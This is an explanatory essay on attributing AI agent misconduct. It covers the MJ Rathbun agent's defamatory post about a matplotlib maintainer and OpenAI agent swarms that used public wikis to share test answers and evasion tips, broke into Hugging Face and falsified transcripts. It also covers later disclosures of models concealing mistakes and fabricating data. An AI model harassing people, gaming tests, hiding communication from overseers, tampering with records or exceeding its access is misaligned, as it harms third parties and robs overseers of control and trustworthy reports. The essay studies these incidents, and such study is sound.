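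A model log records every text that a model received or produced. It is the best single document to have, because a model's reply depends on everything in its input. If the input just before a startling act contains no request for it, nobody ordered it at that moment. But somebody could have ordered it earlier, and the agent could have saved the order in a memory file, so an investigator also needs to know where any memory files came from.

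An agent built on OpenClaw, the free software behind most Moltbook accounts, has several files that can contain instructions from its operator. Snowcrab.dev describes an operator who began by writing three: IDENTITY.md, which defines the agent; SOUL.md, which sets its voice and behaviour; and USER.md, which describes the operator. Someone who publishes only SOUL.md leaves out two other files that could contain instructions.

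Version-control programs such as Git record a date with each saved version of a file. The date comes from the clock on the user's computer, which the user can change. A history that an operator produces after a scandal is therefore weaker evidence than one uploaded to a site such as GitHub beforehand, because GitHub keeps its own record of when files arrive.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The best-documented dispute over an operator's role began on February 10, 2026, when a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, sent a small pull request (a proposed code change) to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing graphs. According to the copy saved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, the change replaced one function with an equivalent that took 24% to 36% less time in tests. Scott Shambaugh is one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, who decide which changes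 the project accepts.

Shambaugh closed the request because the account's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent, and matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code. He had also written up this task for beginners to learn from, which took him longer than making the change himself would have.

The account then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name, and linked to it from the matplotlib discussion. He described the attack in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts with that title. The account had used his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, searched the internet for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. It blamed his decision on insecurity and prejudice. A second post listed lessons from the affair, including that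 a contributor's history can be used as a weapon. The account later published an apology but left the attack online.

The attack persuaded some people. In his second post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked to the attack itself rather than to his account or the full discussion.

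The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harms involving AI, filed the case under a title in which the agent "allegedly" published the post. The least doubtful part of the story is that the account published it. It is less clear who or what decided that it should.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later and said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, open pull requests and respond to issues. They said they had also told it to build a website and blog frequently about its work, including its dealings with people on GitHub. If this statement is accurate, the operator had asked for the code, for some reply when Shambaugh closed the pull request, and more or less for a blog post about the episode, but had not asked for the post to be hostile.

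### What the activity record shows

Shambaugh asked for help analysing the account's behaviour, and Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract it from GitHub. In the third post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh reported that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch.

No single person keeps that up by hand, so the record is strong evidence that software was running the account. Shambaugh called it good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but added that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the attack. The second remark is the one to hold on to. Ordering an attack takes one message and a few seconds, and the rest of the 59 hours would look the same with or without it. (Timing was a poor guide to direction on Moltbook for similar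 reasons.)

The speed of the writing doesn't show how much the operator directed the agent, either. The agent researched Shambaugh and produced two posts of about a thousand words each, back to back, faster than a person could have. An agent acting alone would be expected to work that fast, and so would one whose operator had just typed "write something about this guy". Simon Willison, who had traced the email sent to Rob Pike, wrote in *12th February 2026* (2026), on Simon Willison's Weblog, that an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but that an operator could also trivially prompt one to do it while staying in full control.

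Knowing the operator's time zone would help show whether they ordered the attack. If it appeared at four in the morning where they lived, a direct order would be less likely. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt, so outsiders can't make this check. He also plotted the agent's activity by time of day and concluded that the pattern probably reflected when American users were awake, because the agent was mostly responding to other people.

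### Whether the operator was the operator

Before anyone came forward, Shambaugh set out a test for people who claimed to own the agent. They had to send him a secret string of characters and then post the same string from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone with access to the accounts could pass, and a real operator could do so without giving a name.

This test works well for accounts that people run, but less well for an agent that reads comments from strangers and acts on them. O'Reilly got Grok to post a verification code by asking in the right way, and an impostor might have got MJ Rathbun to post a key. A reader of Shambaugh's blog reported seeing many attempts to plant instructions for the agent in places it would read. A stricter test would require something the agent can't do when asked in a comment, such as stopping all activity during an hour the investigator chooses.

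The person who came forward published a statement on the agent's own blog, which shows access in much the same way as posting a key. Shambaugh then asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account became inactive around that time. The person who published the statement was probably the operator, but having access doesn't show whether they ordered the attack or slept through it.

### What the operator's word is worth

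The fourth post on The Shamblog quotes the operator at length. The operator called the agent a "social experiment" and described giving it very little day-to-day guidance. Most messages were only a few words long, such as "what code did you fix?" or "respond how you want". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported complaints about it, the operator told it only to act more professionally.

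As quoted, the operator's denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", and by far the most likely explanation is a missing "not". The line is literally a confession, but the statements on either side of it are denials, and the operator's writing has plenty of slips. Anyone who shared that line alone would be spreading a confession that the operator almost certainly never made.

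The operator's account doesn't quite match the agent's. Before the operator came forward, the agent commented on GitHub that it had received guidance after the matplotlib incident to work out issues with maintainers and not waste tokens arguing. The operator recalled one remark about professionalism and added "That was it". The operator may have forgotten a later message, or the agent may have garbled what it was told. The agent also said in the comment that it had been deployed by itself, and Shambaugh advised against relying much on the comment. A few days later, he nevertheless listed it as evidence that the agent had acted alone.

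The operator had a reason to play down any involvement. Ordering a false attack on a named volunteer is worse than failing to supervise a program, and it could bring a defamation claim. In the statement, the operator admits, among other things, to barely watching the agent and to switching between models from several companies so that none of the companies could see everything it was doing. These admissions make the statement only slightly more believable, even though they are embarrassing, because someone might admit to carelessness to avoid blame for something worse.

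Suppose that 95% of operators who hadn't ordered the attack would deny ordering it when they came forward, and that 80% of those who had ordered it would also deny it. If these guesses are right, the operator's denial has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so it is almost no evidence that the operator didn't order the attack.

Other features of the statement are also weaker evidence of guilt than they seem. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a grudging apology that begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you", but an innocent operator could also have written a grudging apology. Staying anonymous protected the operator from a large number of angry strangers, which an innocent operator would also want. The operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh thinks the operator was too interested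 in the experiment to stop it.

The operator could have offered better evidence without revealing a name. The message log for the hours before the attack would show whether the operator ordered it. An operator can forge a log, but this one would have to match every public action the agent took over 59 hours, to the minute. The company whose model wrote the attack may also have kept the exact input and output, which the operator could have shown to one person both sides trusted.

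### The personality file

The operator published the agent's SOUL.md. OpenClaw's default version opens by telling the agent that it is not a chatbot and is "becoming someone". MJ Rathbun's version opened "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It also told the agent to have strong opinions, to push back, and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". A section headed "The Only Real Rule" began with an instruction not to be an asshole.

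Either the operator or the agent could have written any given line, because the default file invites the agent to update it. Shambaugh therefore considered two scenarios in which nobody ordered the attack. In one, the operator wrote a combative file and the attack was a foreseeable result. In the other, the agent gradually edited its own personality until it was ready to attack someone. He thought the operator had probably added some lines and the agent had changed others.

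The errors in the file are the best clue to who wrote it. It has "Your a" for "You're a" and misspells "amendment" in a line about free speech. Language models rarely make these mistakes, so those lines look like a person's work. Other lines are in the tidy style of a chatbot.

Shambaugh noticed another clue, which is that the operator's statement had curly apostrophes while the agent's posts had plain ones. He suggested that the operator had written the statement in a word processor and pasted it in. This is good evidence that the attack and the statement reached the blog by different routes. It doesn't show whether the operator ordered the attack, because the agent would have used plain apostrophes either way.

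In the copy of SOUL.md on Shambaugh's blog, the apostrophes are all plain except in the entry that begins "Don’t stand down" and contains the line about bullying, where they are all curly. That entry was probably written separately from the rest. The operator told Shambaugh that they didn't know when that entry and the one on free speech had appeared or changed. The free speech entry has a spelling mistake that looks human, and the "Don’t stand down" entry has curly apostrophes like those in the operator's own writing.

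This makes it somewhat more likely that the operator wrote both, and either forgot or preferred not to say so. It isn't proof, because some models produce curly apostrophes and the agent could have copied the entry from a web page. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, and the operator thought it might have picked things up there.

Two more considerations are weak evidence against gradual self-editing. In *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, Larson (2026) judged from the agent's website that it had been running for no more than four days when it published the attack. That is a short time for a personality to drift, although an agent can rewrite a file in seconds. The file also included an instruction for the agent to inform the user whenever it changed the file. If the agent complied, the operator received a message about each edit, and those messages would show who wrote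 what.

This is why Shambaugh had asked for the history of SOUL.md as well as its text. The operator gave him only the final version. The agent also published a copy, which matched except that the last several lines were missing. Shambaugh counted the match in favour of the operator's account, but both copies came from a machine the operator controlled, so they aren't independent.

### Testing Shambaugh's odds

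Shambaugh, the target of the attack, gave a probability for each of three explanations. It is unusual for a target to set out the case against his own view so fully.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence that Shambaugh gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without the operator ordering, reviewing or approving the attack | 75% | Continuous activity; speed; AI writing style; a personality file that fits; the apology and the lack of further attacks; the operator's denial |
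| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it happening and approved it | 20% | An anonymous operator whose statement may be invented; no private logs; the ability to send messages throughout; hype around OpenClaw; the six-day wait |
| There was no agent, and a person wrote the attack or generated it in a chat window | 5% | No earlier attack of this type; a study of human involvement on Moltbook |

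Most of the evidence in the top row only shows that a model wrote the text and software posted it. The writing style, the speed, the invented facts, the existing blog and the 59 hours of activity are reasons to doubt that a person was typing. They would be just as likely if the operator had ordered the attack, so they don't affect the ratio between 75% and 20%.

The evidence for a human posing as an agent is weak. The Moltbook figure he cites, Li's 54.8%, measured irregular timing, not impersonation. The lack of earlier attacks is more interesting, but it also belongs in the middle row. Software developers have written angry posts about rejected code for decades, but an agent doing so unprompted would have been new. However, OpenClaw had only just become popular, so there had been little time for an agent to do this earlier.

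Some items on the list support more than one reading. Shambaugh thought the apology didn't fit an operator who was trolling. Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* took the same apology as a sign that someone was monitoring the agent. If the operator's account is right, both are partly right, since the operator heard about the complaints and told the agent to be more professional, and a model will readily turn that into an apology. The same account weakens another of Shambaugh's items, that the attack stayed online after the apology, which he took as a sign that no operator was present. The operator says they were present, knew that people were angry, and left the attack up.

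A cryptocurrency named after the agent appeared an hour or two after the story began to spread on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Making money from the coin could have been a motive for staging the incident. Shambaugh thought it more likely that opportunists created the coin, and the timing supports him, since someone who had planned the incident could have had the coin ready before the story spread.

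That leaves rather few items that bear on whether the operator gave the order. Give the denial a ratio of 1.2, as above. Let the apology and the lack of further attacks count 1.5 in favour of an agent acting alone, and let the operator's six-day silence count 0.8, which is slightly against. Starting from even odds between "alone" and "ordered", and leaving the 5% aside,

$$1.2\times 1.5\times 0.8 = 1.44, \qquad \frac{1.44}{1+1.44}\approx 59\%$$

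Shambaugh's 75% and 20% amount to odds of 3.75 to 1. To reach those odds from the figures used here, a reader needs another factor of about 2.6. It could come from a prior belief that OpenClaw agents do this kind of thing unprompted, which Shambaugh seems to have held from the start. In his first post, before there was an activity record or a statement, he thought it more than likely that no human had told the agent to attack him. The factor could also come from the personality file, which makes an unprompted attack easier to believe. But the operator published that file after the event, and an operator who had ordered the attack and wanted an excuse would have published something very similar.

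An unprompted attack remains the most likely explanation, but 75% looks a little high given the public evidence. Something like 60% to 70% is easier to defend, though different guesses would give different numbers. A reader named Évelyne made the best case against an unprompted attack in a comment on the fourth post. She thought the attack's tone was too different from the rest of the agent's blog, and suspected that a person who had been role-playing through the agent took the rejection personally. She could be right, but the rejection itself, or the operator's habit of switching between models, could also explain the change in tone.

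The line between the top two rows is also less clear than the numbers make it look. The operator usually answered reports of GitHub comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". If the agent reported that Shambaugh had closed its request and got that reply, the operator would have known about the dispute and approved a response without knowing what it would be. Shambaugh would presumably count this as the agent acting alone, but many people would not.

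Shambaugh also changed what he counted as autonomous. In his second post, he grouped an agent whose file told it to retaliate with one whose operator had ordered the attack. In his fourth, a combative file written by the operator counts towards the 75%. Someone who quotes "75% autonomous" may therefore be including a case that he had earlier described as human prompting.

Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026), argued that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. He is right that the prompt would settle the question. He also said there was no evidence that the agent acted without supervision, but 59 hours of regular activity is evidence that it did, at least for most of that time.

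### Whether the operator explains the attack

Even if everyone accepted that nobody ordered the attack, they could still disagree about what explains it.

Many of Shambaugh's readers thought the operator directed the agent's behaviour. One compared the operator's defence to firing a gun without looking and then disclaiming whatever the bullet hit. The operator gave the agent a blog, told it that it was a god and should push back against people, and hardly looked at what it published. Larson likewise said that "generative AI users" had breached matplotlib's policy, with the agent as their tool. On this reading, the agent behaved combatively because it had been given a combative personality, and the case is better evidence about the operator than about AI.

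Shambaugh drew the opposite lesson from the same file. People who want a model to misbehave usually have to trick it with elaborate prompts, and this file had none. He quoted another blogger, Theahura, who called it a very tame configuration with no instruction to be malicious. The agent also arguably broke the file's one real rule, along with a line favouring charm over cruelty. If a few lines of swagger are enough to make the agent research and attack a stranger over a rejected pull request, that is a finding about the agent, and it applies to everyone who writes a similar file.

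Shambaugh's weaker argument for this was that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if someone asked on their websites, while this agent was willing. A reader who signed as "ag" replied that a person would have asked for an emotional response to discrimination, not a manipulative hit piece, and that a model might well agree to that. The absence of a refusal is therefore poor evidence about the agent or the operator.

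On either reading, the operator is to blame for choosing to run the agent and for not stopping it when they could have, even if the attack came as a complete surprise. But the readings lead to different predictions about what would happen if agents with different SOUL.md files were given the same rejection. If agents with the default file attacked the maintainer about as often as agents with MJ Rathbun's, the personality would explain very little. If the attacks disappeared when someone deleted "Don't stand down", that line would explain a lot. Nobody can run this exact experiment without knowing which model wrote the attack, and the operator had been switching between several.

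Shambaugh came to think that the exact degree of autonomy doesn't matter much to the public, because personal attacks that take little effort are dangerous whether people order them or agents produce them unasked. That is reasonable for someone in his position, since the post did him the same harm either way. The degree of autonomy matters more for deciding what to do next. Ordered attacks call for ways to identify and punish operators, while unprompted ones would continue even if every operator meant well.

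### The Ars Technica retraction

On February 13 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with quotations attributed to Shambaugh. He had never spoken to the site and didn't recognise the quotations, which weren't in his blog post either. Two days later, Ars Technica retracted the article and admitted in its *Editor’s Note* (2026) that an AI tool had fabricated them.

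Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* gives the reporter's explanation. He said he was working with a fever and tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract exact quotations from sources. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and during that conversation he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which he mistook for exact quotations. Comparing the quotations with Shambaugh's public post would have exposed the mistake in a minute or two.

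The retraction could easily have misled readers too. Shambaugh worried that a vague notice about the site's standards would make people doubt the attack itself, so he asked Ars Technica to restore the article's text and say specifically why it was retracted. The invented quotations were attributed to Shambaugh. The pull request, the attack and the activity record were all on GitHub, where anyone could check them without the article.

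## Tracing unexplained agent activity to a company

MJ Rathbun was a single agent, and its operator came forward within about a week. But thousands of agents can also appear on someone else's website without anyone saying who runs them. Anyone trying to identify the company then has to rely on the traces the agents left.

A report in September 2026 sounded invented but turned out to be true. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, published by Reuters on September 4, Seetharaman and Satter reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, and used it as a message board for cheating on tests. The reporters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter and on research published the same day by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. The researchers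 had found the posts in late August while looking for signs of AI agents on the open internet.

DseWiki received about 20 edits in the decade before the agents arrived, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents made roughly 17,000, under more than 3,700 names, and left about 1,000 more posts on other sites. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents first posted links on DseWiki on May 24 and that a moderator began cleaning up on June 2. About 13,000 edits followed in the week from June 16. The activity dropped to zero on June 22, apart from a last flurry on July 1 and 2.

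In the posts, the agents shared answers to timed research questions, along with advice on evading restrictions and the wiki's moderator.

### Whose agents they were

The researchers can't have invented the posts afterwards. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their data, which Willison turned into a searchable database. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, also told Reuters that its operator had spent hours cleaning up. But someone other than OpenAI could have run the agents in May and June, such as a hoaxer or another company testing its own agents.

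About half of the names the agents gave themselves suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". A hoaxer could easily have made these up. Language models also sometimes name the wrong company as their maker, because their training data contains so much text from and about ChatGPT. The names were a good reason to look at OpenAI first, but only weak evidence that the agents were OpenAI's.

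The speed and subject matter of the posts are better evidence that agents wrote them than that the agents were OpenAI's. The researchers told Reuters that the posts appeared at superhuman speed and dealt with the sort of technical questions that AI companies use in training and testing. A hoaxer could have set a few hundred agents to work on similar questions, and plenty of companies and universities do so for legitimate reasons.

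The network addresses are harder to fake. A web server records the address of each machine that connects to it and sends its reply there, so visitors can't simply make one up. About 98.5% of the edits came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. But anyone with a credit card can rent a machine on Azure, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models there, so the edits could have come from another customer's agents, even if those agents ran on OpenAI's models.

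The best evidence linking the agents to OpenAI came from visitors who didn't edit the wiki. On June 21, according to SiliconANGLE, addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki the way a person would. The agents' editing stopped the next day. A hoaxer would have needed access to OpenAI's network to fake those visits. The moderator could have seen the names and complained to OpenAI, which would explain the visits, but OpenAI couldn't have switched off somebody else's agents. The editing had been going on for four weeks, so an unrelated stop had only about a 1 in 30 chance of falling on the day after the first visit.

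Two details weaken the link to OpenAI a little. First, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, connects the visitors to OpenAI through known URLs, not network addresses. If she means the page a visitor clicked from, the visitor's browser supplies that information and anyone can fake it. Second, the flurry of activity in July may have come from OpenAI agents that the company had missed, new ones it had started, or somebody else's agents that had found the wiki.

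Here is how the pieces might add up, with invented figures. Start with odds of 1 to 4 that OpenAI ran the agents. Let the names have a likelihood ratio of 2, the Azure addresses 4, and the visits followed by the stop 20:

$$\frac{1}{4}\times 2\times 4 = 2 \;\;(67\%), \qquad 2\times 20 = 40 \;\;(98\%)$$

Without the visits, a careful reader could only have called OpenAI the leading suspect. The figure of 20 would be too high if a hoaxer had been watching the wiki's public logs and stopped posting after seeing OpenAI arrive. But a hoaxer who went to that trouble would be unlikely to tell nobody about the posts for two months.

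Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) lists the link to OpenAI among the researchers' educated guesses. Reuters' unnamed sources inside the company supported that guess. OpenAI confirmed it on September 5 in a post on X, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. The company referred to "our agents", and it could be wrong about that only if it had misread its own records.

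### What the researchers lacked

The researchers could read what the agents wrote to each other, but not the agents' instructions or their private reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. Von Arx inferred that OpenAI was extremely unlikely to have wanted any of this, and she was probably right. OpenAI has said that it keeps agents apart in most of its training and testing, but lets them delegate work and communicate in some of it, so agents that cooperate aren't necessarily breaking a rule. The researchers believed that OpenAI had told the agents to look things up without posting anything. That fits how the agents behaved, but outsiders can't confirm it without seeing the instructions.

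Outsiders also could not tell how so many agents had found the same forgotten wiki. Willison suggested that training had rewarded earlier agents for using it, so later ones could go to it without having to discover it. Only OpenAI's training records could confirm that.

The posts are also only the agents' own accounts of what happened. An agent that told the others a trick had worked may have been mistaken, just as the agent that emailed Rob Pike got the day number wrong.

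OpenAI's acknowledgement filled none of these gaps. The company confirmed where the activity came from but did not comment on the researchers' account of the tasks, according to a news agency report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*„ОупънЕйАй“ призна за злоупотреби на нейни агенти с германски сайт*).

### The hunt for more sites

Within hours of the researchers' report, other people were finding more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases. By September 10, Swarmchasers, a volunteer group he belonged to, had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts. Nobody had independently confirmed much of the material,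 and the volunteers hadn't traced most of the sites to any company.

Other reports sounded more certain. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six individuals and groups. One counted at least 10 sites, another 18, and Von Arx's group 23. Reuters couldn't verify each claim, but everyone its reporters spoke to put the number above 10, and most named the same core set of sites.

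Both accounts can be right, because a "match" can be strong or weak evidence. Some investigators found identical strings of data on DseWiki and on another site at around the same time. If the string is long and arbitrary, the same swarm almost certainly left both copies. Since OpenAI has acknowledged the wiki, the activity on the second site can then be traced to OpenAI too. A shared username or turn of phrase doesn't support this inference, because language models from different companies have learned from much of the same text and often write alike. Improvised message boards don't identify OpenAI either, because other companies' agents have also set them up.

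False matches are a bigger problem in large searches. In an invented example, a program checks 10,000 old wikis, 20 of which the agents used. It catches 18 of those and wrongly flags one in 200 of the rest, or about 50. Only 18 of the 68 hits are real, about 26%, even though the program correctly rules out 99.5% of the wikis the agents didn't use. Suppose the searcher also requires the same obscure test question and a date in May or June, which leaves 12 real hits and one false one. Then 92% of the hits are real, but the search misses six sites that the looser one found.

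Some hits will be copies of the evidence, such as news stories or mirrors of the wiki. Once the phrases were public, anybody could paste them into an abandoned wiki and claim to have found them there. A new find is much stronger evidence if a record outside the finder's control, such as an archived copy, dates it to before September 4. The researchers could have held back a few recurring features of the posts and checked whether new finds contained them, as police do with details of a crime. That would have caught imitators, but it would have made the original report harder for others to check.

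The best later evidence came from places where a prankster was unlikely to plant anything. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that software developer Kenneth DeGraff traced the activity to a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. The page recorded tens of thousands of visits to one campus news link, and the entries included the agents' queries for FBI crime figures. Other researchers found more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. A high school chemistry wiki had nearly 30 edits dated between May and July.

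### Six days inside OpenAI

A few weeks before the wiki story broke, three outsiders had seen much more of a separate incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three learned during six days at OpenAI, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control.

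| | German wiki, from outside | Hugging Face, from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | About 18,000 posts | More than 70,000 messages and files |
| Private reasoning | None | About 1,300 transcripts |
| Instructions | Inferred from behaviour | Known: the task, and a rule about how to solve it |
| Models involved | Unknown | About 95% an unreleased research model, 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Who chose the period to study | The researchers | OpenAI |
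| Who can recheck the work | Anyone | Only people OpenAI lets in |

With the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues could link a message to the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. They could see, for example, that agents had recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. They could also see where agents were mistaken. The agents based much of their plotting on the belief that an automated grader would read their transcripts, but as the investigators understood it, OpenAI had never set up that check. Someone with only the messages might well have believed that the check existed.

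Even so, the investigators needed all three visits to get some basic facts right. They first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, referred to a stage of some project. On the third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name.

The first set of about 285 transcripts would also tend to overrepresent the agents that took part in the intrusion, because OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of it. After the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. To test this larger set, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

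The investigators were unusually frank about what they couldn't establish. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later. The agreed scope also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and how OpenAI itself handled the incident.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. It cut some context about how the research model had been trained and used. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI made no other redactions important to the conclusions. Such a statement is useful because readers can't see what a company removed, but they can learn whether the investigators thought it mattered.

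The records weren't entirely reliable, because some of the agents had tampered with them. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained control of the system that stored it, but the investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages much.

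The sheer amount of text caused a further difficulty. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and checked what they could. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators admitted that they might not have caught the model if it had lied to them. (The volunteers who sent AI agents to look for swarms on other wikis had the same problem, with less time to check.)

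METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators acknowledge in a footnote to the report that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their wording and redactions. Critics objected to the arrangement itself. Peter Wildeford, who researches AI policy, told Fortune that OpenAI's terms had made a truly independent investigation impossible, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that METR's access was entirely at OpenAI's discretion.

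Their criticism applies mainly to what the report leaves out. Wijk and colleagues describe about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacking another company. OpenAI, their host, would hardly have wanted that finding, so there is little reason to doubt it. But the absence of other incidents from the report is almost no evidence that they didn't happen, because the investigators had agreed not to look for them. According to another footnote, several OpenAI researchers had noticed these models setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The report came out on August 26, nine days before Reuters broke the DseWiki story.

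### The company as a witness

A company usually knows more about its agents than anyone else and has the most reason to distort the truth about them. OpenAI's statement about DseWiki was more credible than the fast-food chains' denials because it went against the company's interest. However, the evidence was already public and Reuters had sources inside the company, so admitting the basic fact did it little harm. OpenAI also said it hadn't disclosed the incident because it considered it "similar to the ones we'd shared". That excuse served the company's interest, and may or may not be the real reason.

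The exact wording of such statements matters. OpenAI wrote that its agents had written to "several internet sites", which means more than one but doesn't identify any. It also wrote that it had disclosed the Hugging Face breach the very next day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), the agents got in on July 9, Hugging Face made the break-in public a week later, and OpenAI admitted on July 21 that the agents were its own. So "the next day" can only mean the day after OpenAI learned of its own role. Martin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the hack from Hugging Face.

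Denials can be narrow in the same way. Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials kept the wiki incident quiet, and that attempts to widen an internal investigation met resistance from people including legal advisers. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Willison called this "quite narrow", and it is, because it would be true even if managers had blocked the wider investigation without the lawyers' involvement. The denial is a reason to be less confident in the claim about the lawyers, but it gives little reason to doubt the rest of the report.

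(Willison couldn't see why OpenAI would cover up something that was sitting on dozens of public websites. But it sat there for two months before anyone outside noticed, so keeping quiet may have looked like a reasonable bet.)

When asked how many sites were affected, OpenAI told Reuters that it had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That answer does not rule out smaller or less severe incidents at any number of other sites.

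Silence is harder to interpret, because companies ignore false accusations as well as true ones. It is most informative when an innocent company could easily have answered. Suppose that 20% of wrongly accused companies would fail to deny a story like the one about DseWiki, compared with 90% of rightly accused ones. The lack of a denial then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. But Reuters and the researchers had declined to give OpenAI the report before publication, and an innocent company might well wait to read it. If that raises the 20% to 60%, the ratio falls to 1.5. OpenAI's spokesperson did say that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face, which is more revealing because it would be difficult for the company to know that about activity that wasn't its own.

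After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask whether OpenAI knew of any similar cases. According to Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer. If it knew of none, it could easily have said so, which made the refusal a reason to keep looking. But the refusal was not a confession, because lawyers often advise against answering such letters at all.

People outside the company can sometimes check what it says. On September 5 OpenAI wrote that it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways. Four days later Reuters quoted Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, as saying the company had not contacted him. OpenAI may not have got to him yet, but he was an obvious person to notify.

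### Disclosures since September, and the law

On September 16, OpenAI published six more incidents and a framework for reporting such cases (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). The incidents included models hiding mistakes from users, making up data and putting files on the internet without permission. Under the framework, employees can flag cases for the company's safety teams to investigate. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to prioritise new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety.

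OpenAI had little to gain by inventing these incidents, so its reports are good evidence that they happened. The reports are poor evidence that there were no others. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI warned the six were an initial set and not a full account, and that the company had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after third parties made them public. A rule that favours novelty will also leave out further cases of familiar behaviour, which is the reason OpenAI gave for not mentioning the wiki.

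The reports also came late. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists the dates on which OpenAI discovered the incidents. The most recent discovery was on August 9, 38 days before publication, and at least three were on May 25, 114 days before. Anyone who searched for a company statement about those three during the summer would have found nothing and could easily have concluded that a true report was false.

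On October 5, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, notes that the foundation discovered this itself and that OpenAI had not reported it. A site's operator has full server logs, so it can trace agents much more easily than volunteers who can only read the posts. On October 16, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that it had taken months to discover or disclose them.

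Much of this reporting is voluntary. According to Nolan, no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one on DseWiki. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a procedure for external reporting. But the Act defines such incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events.

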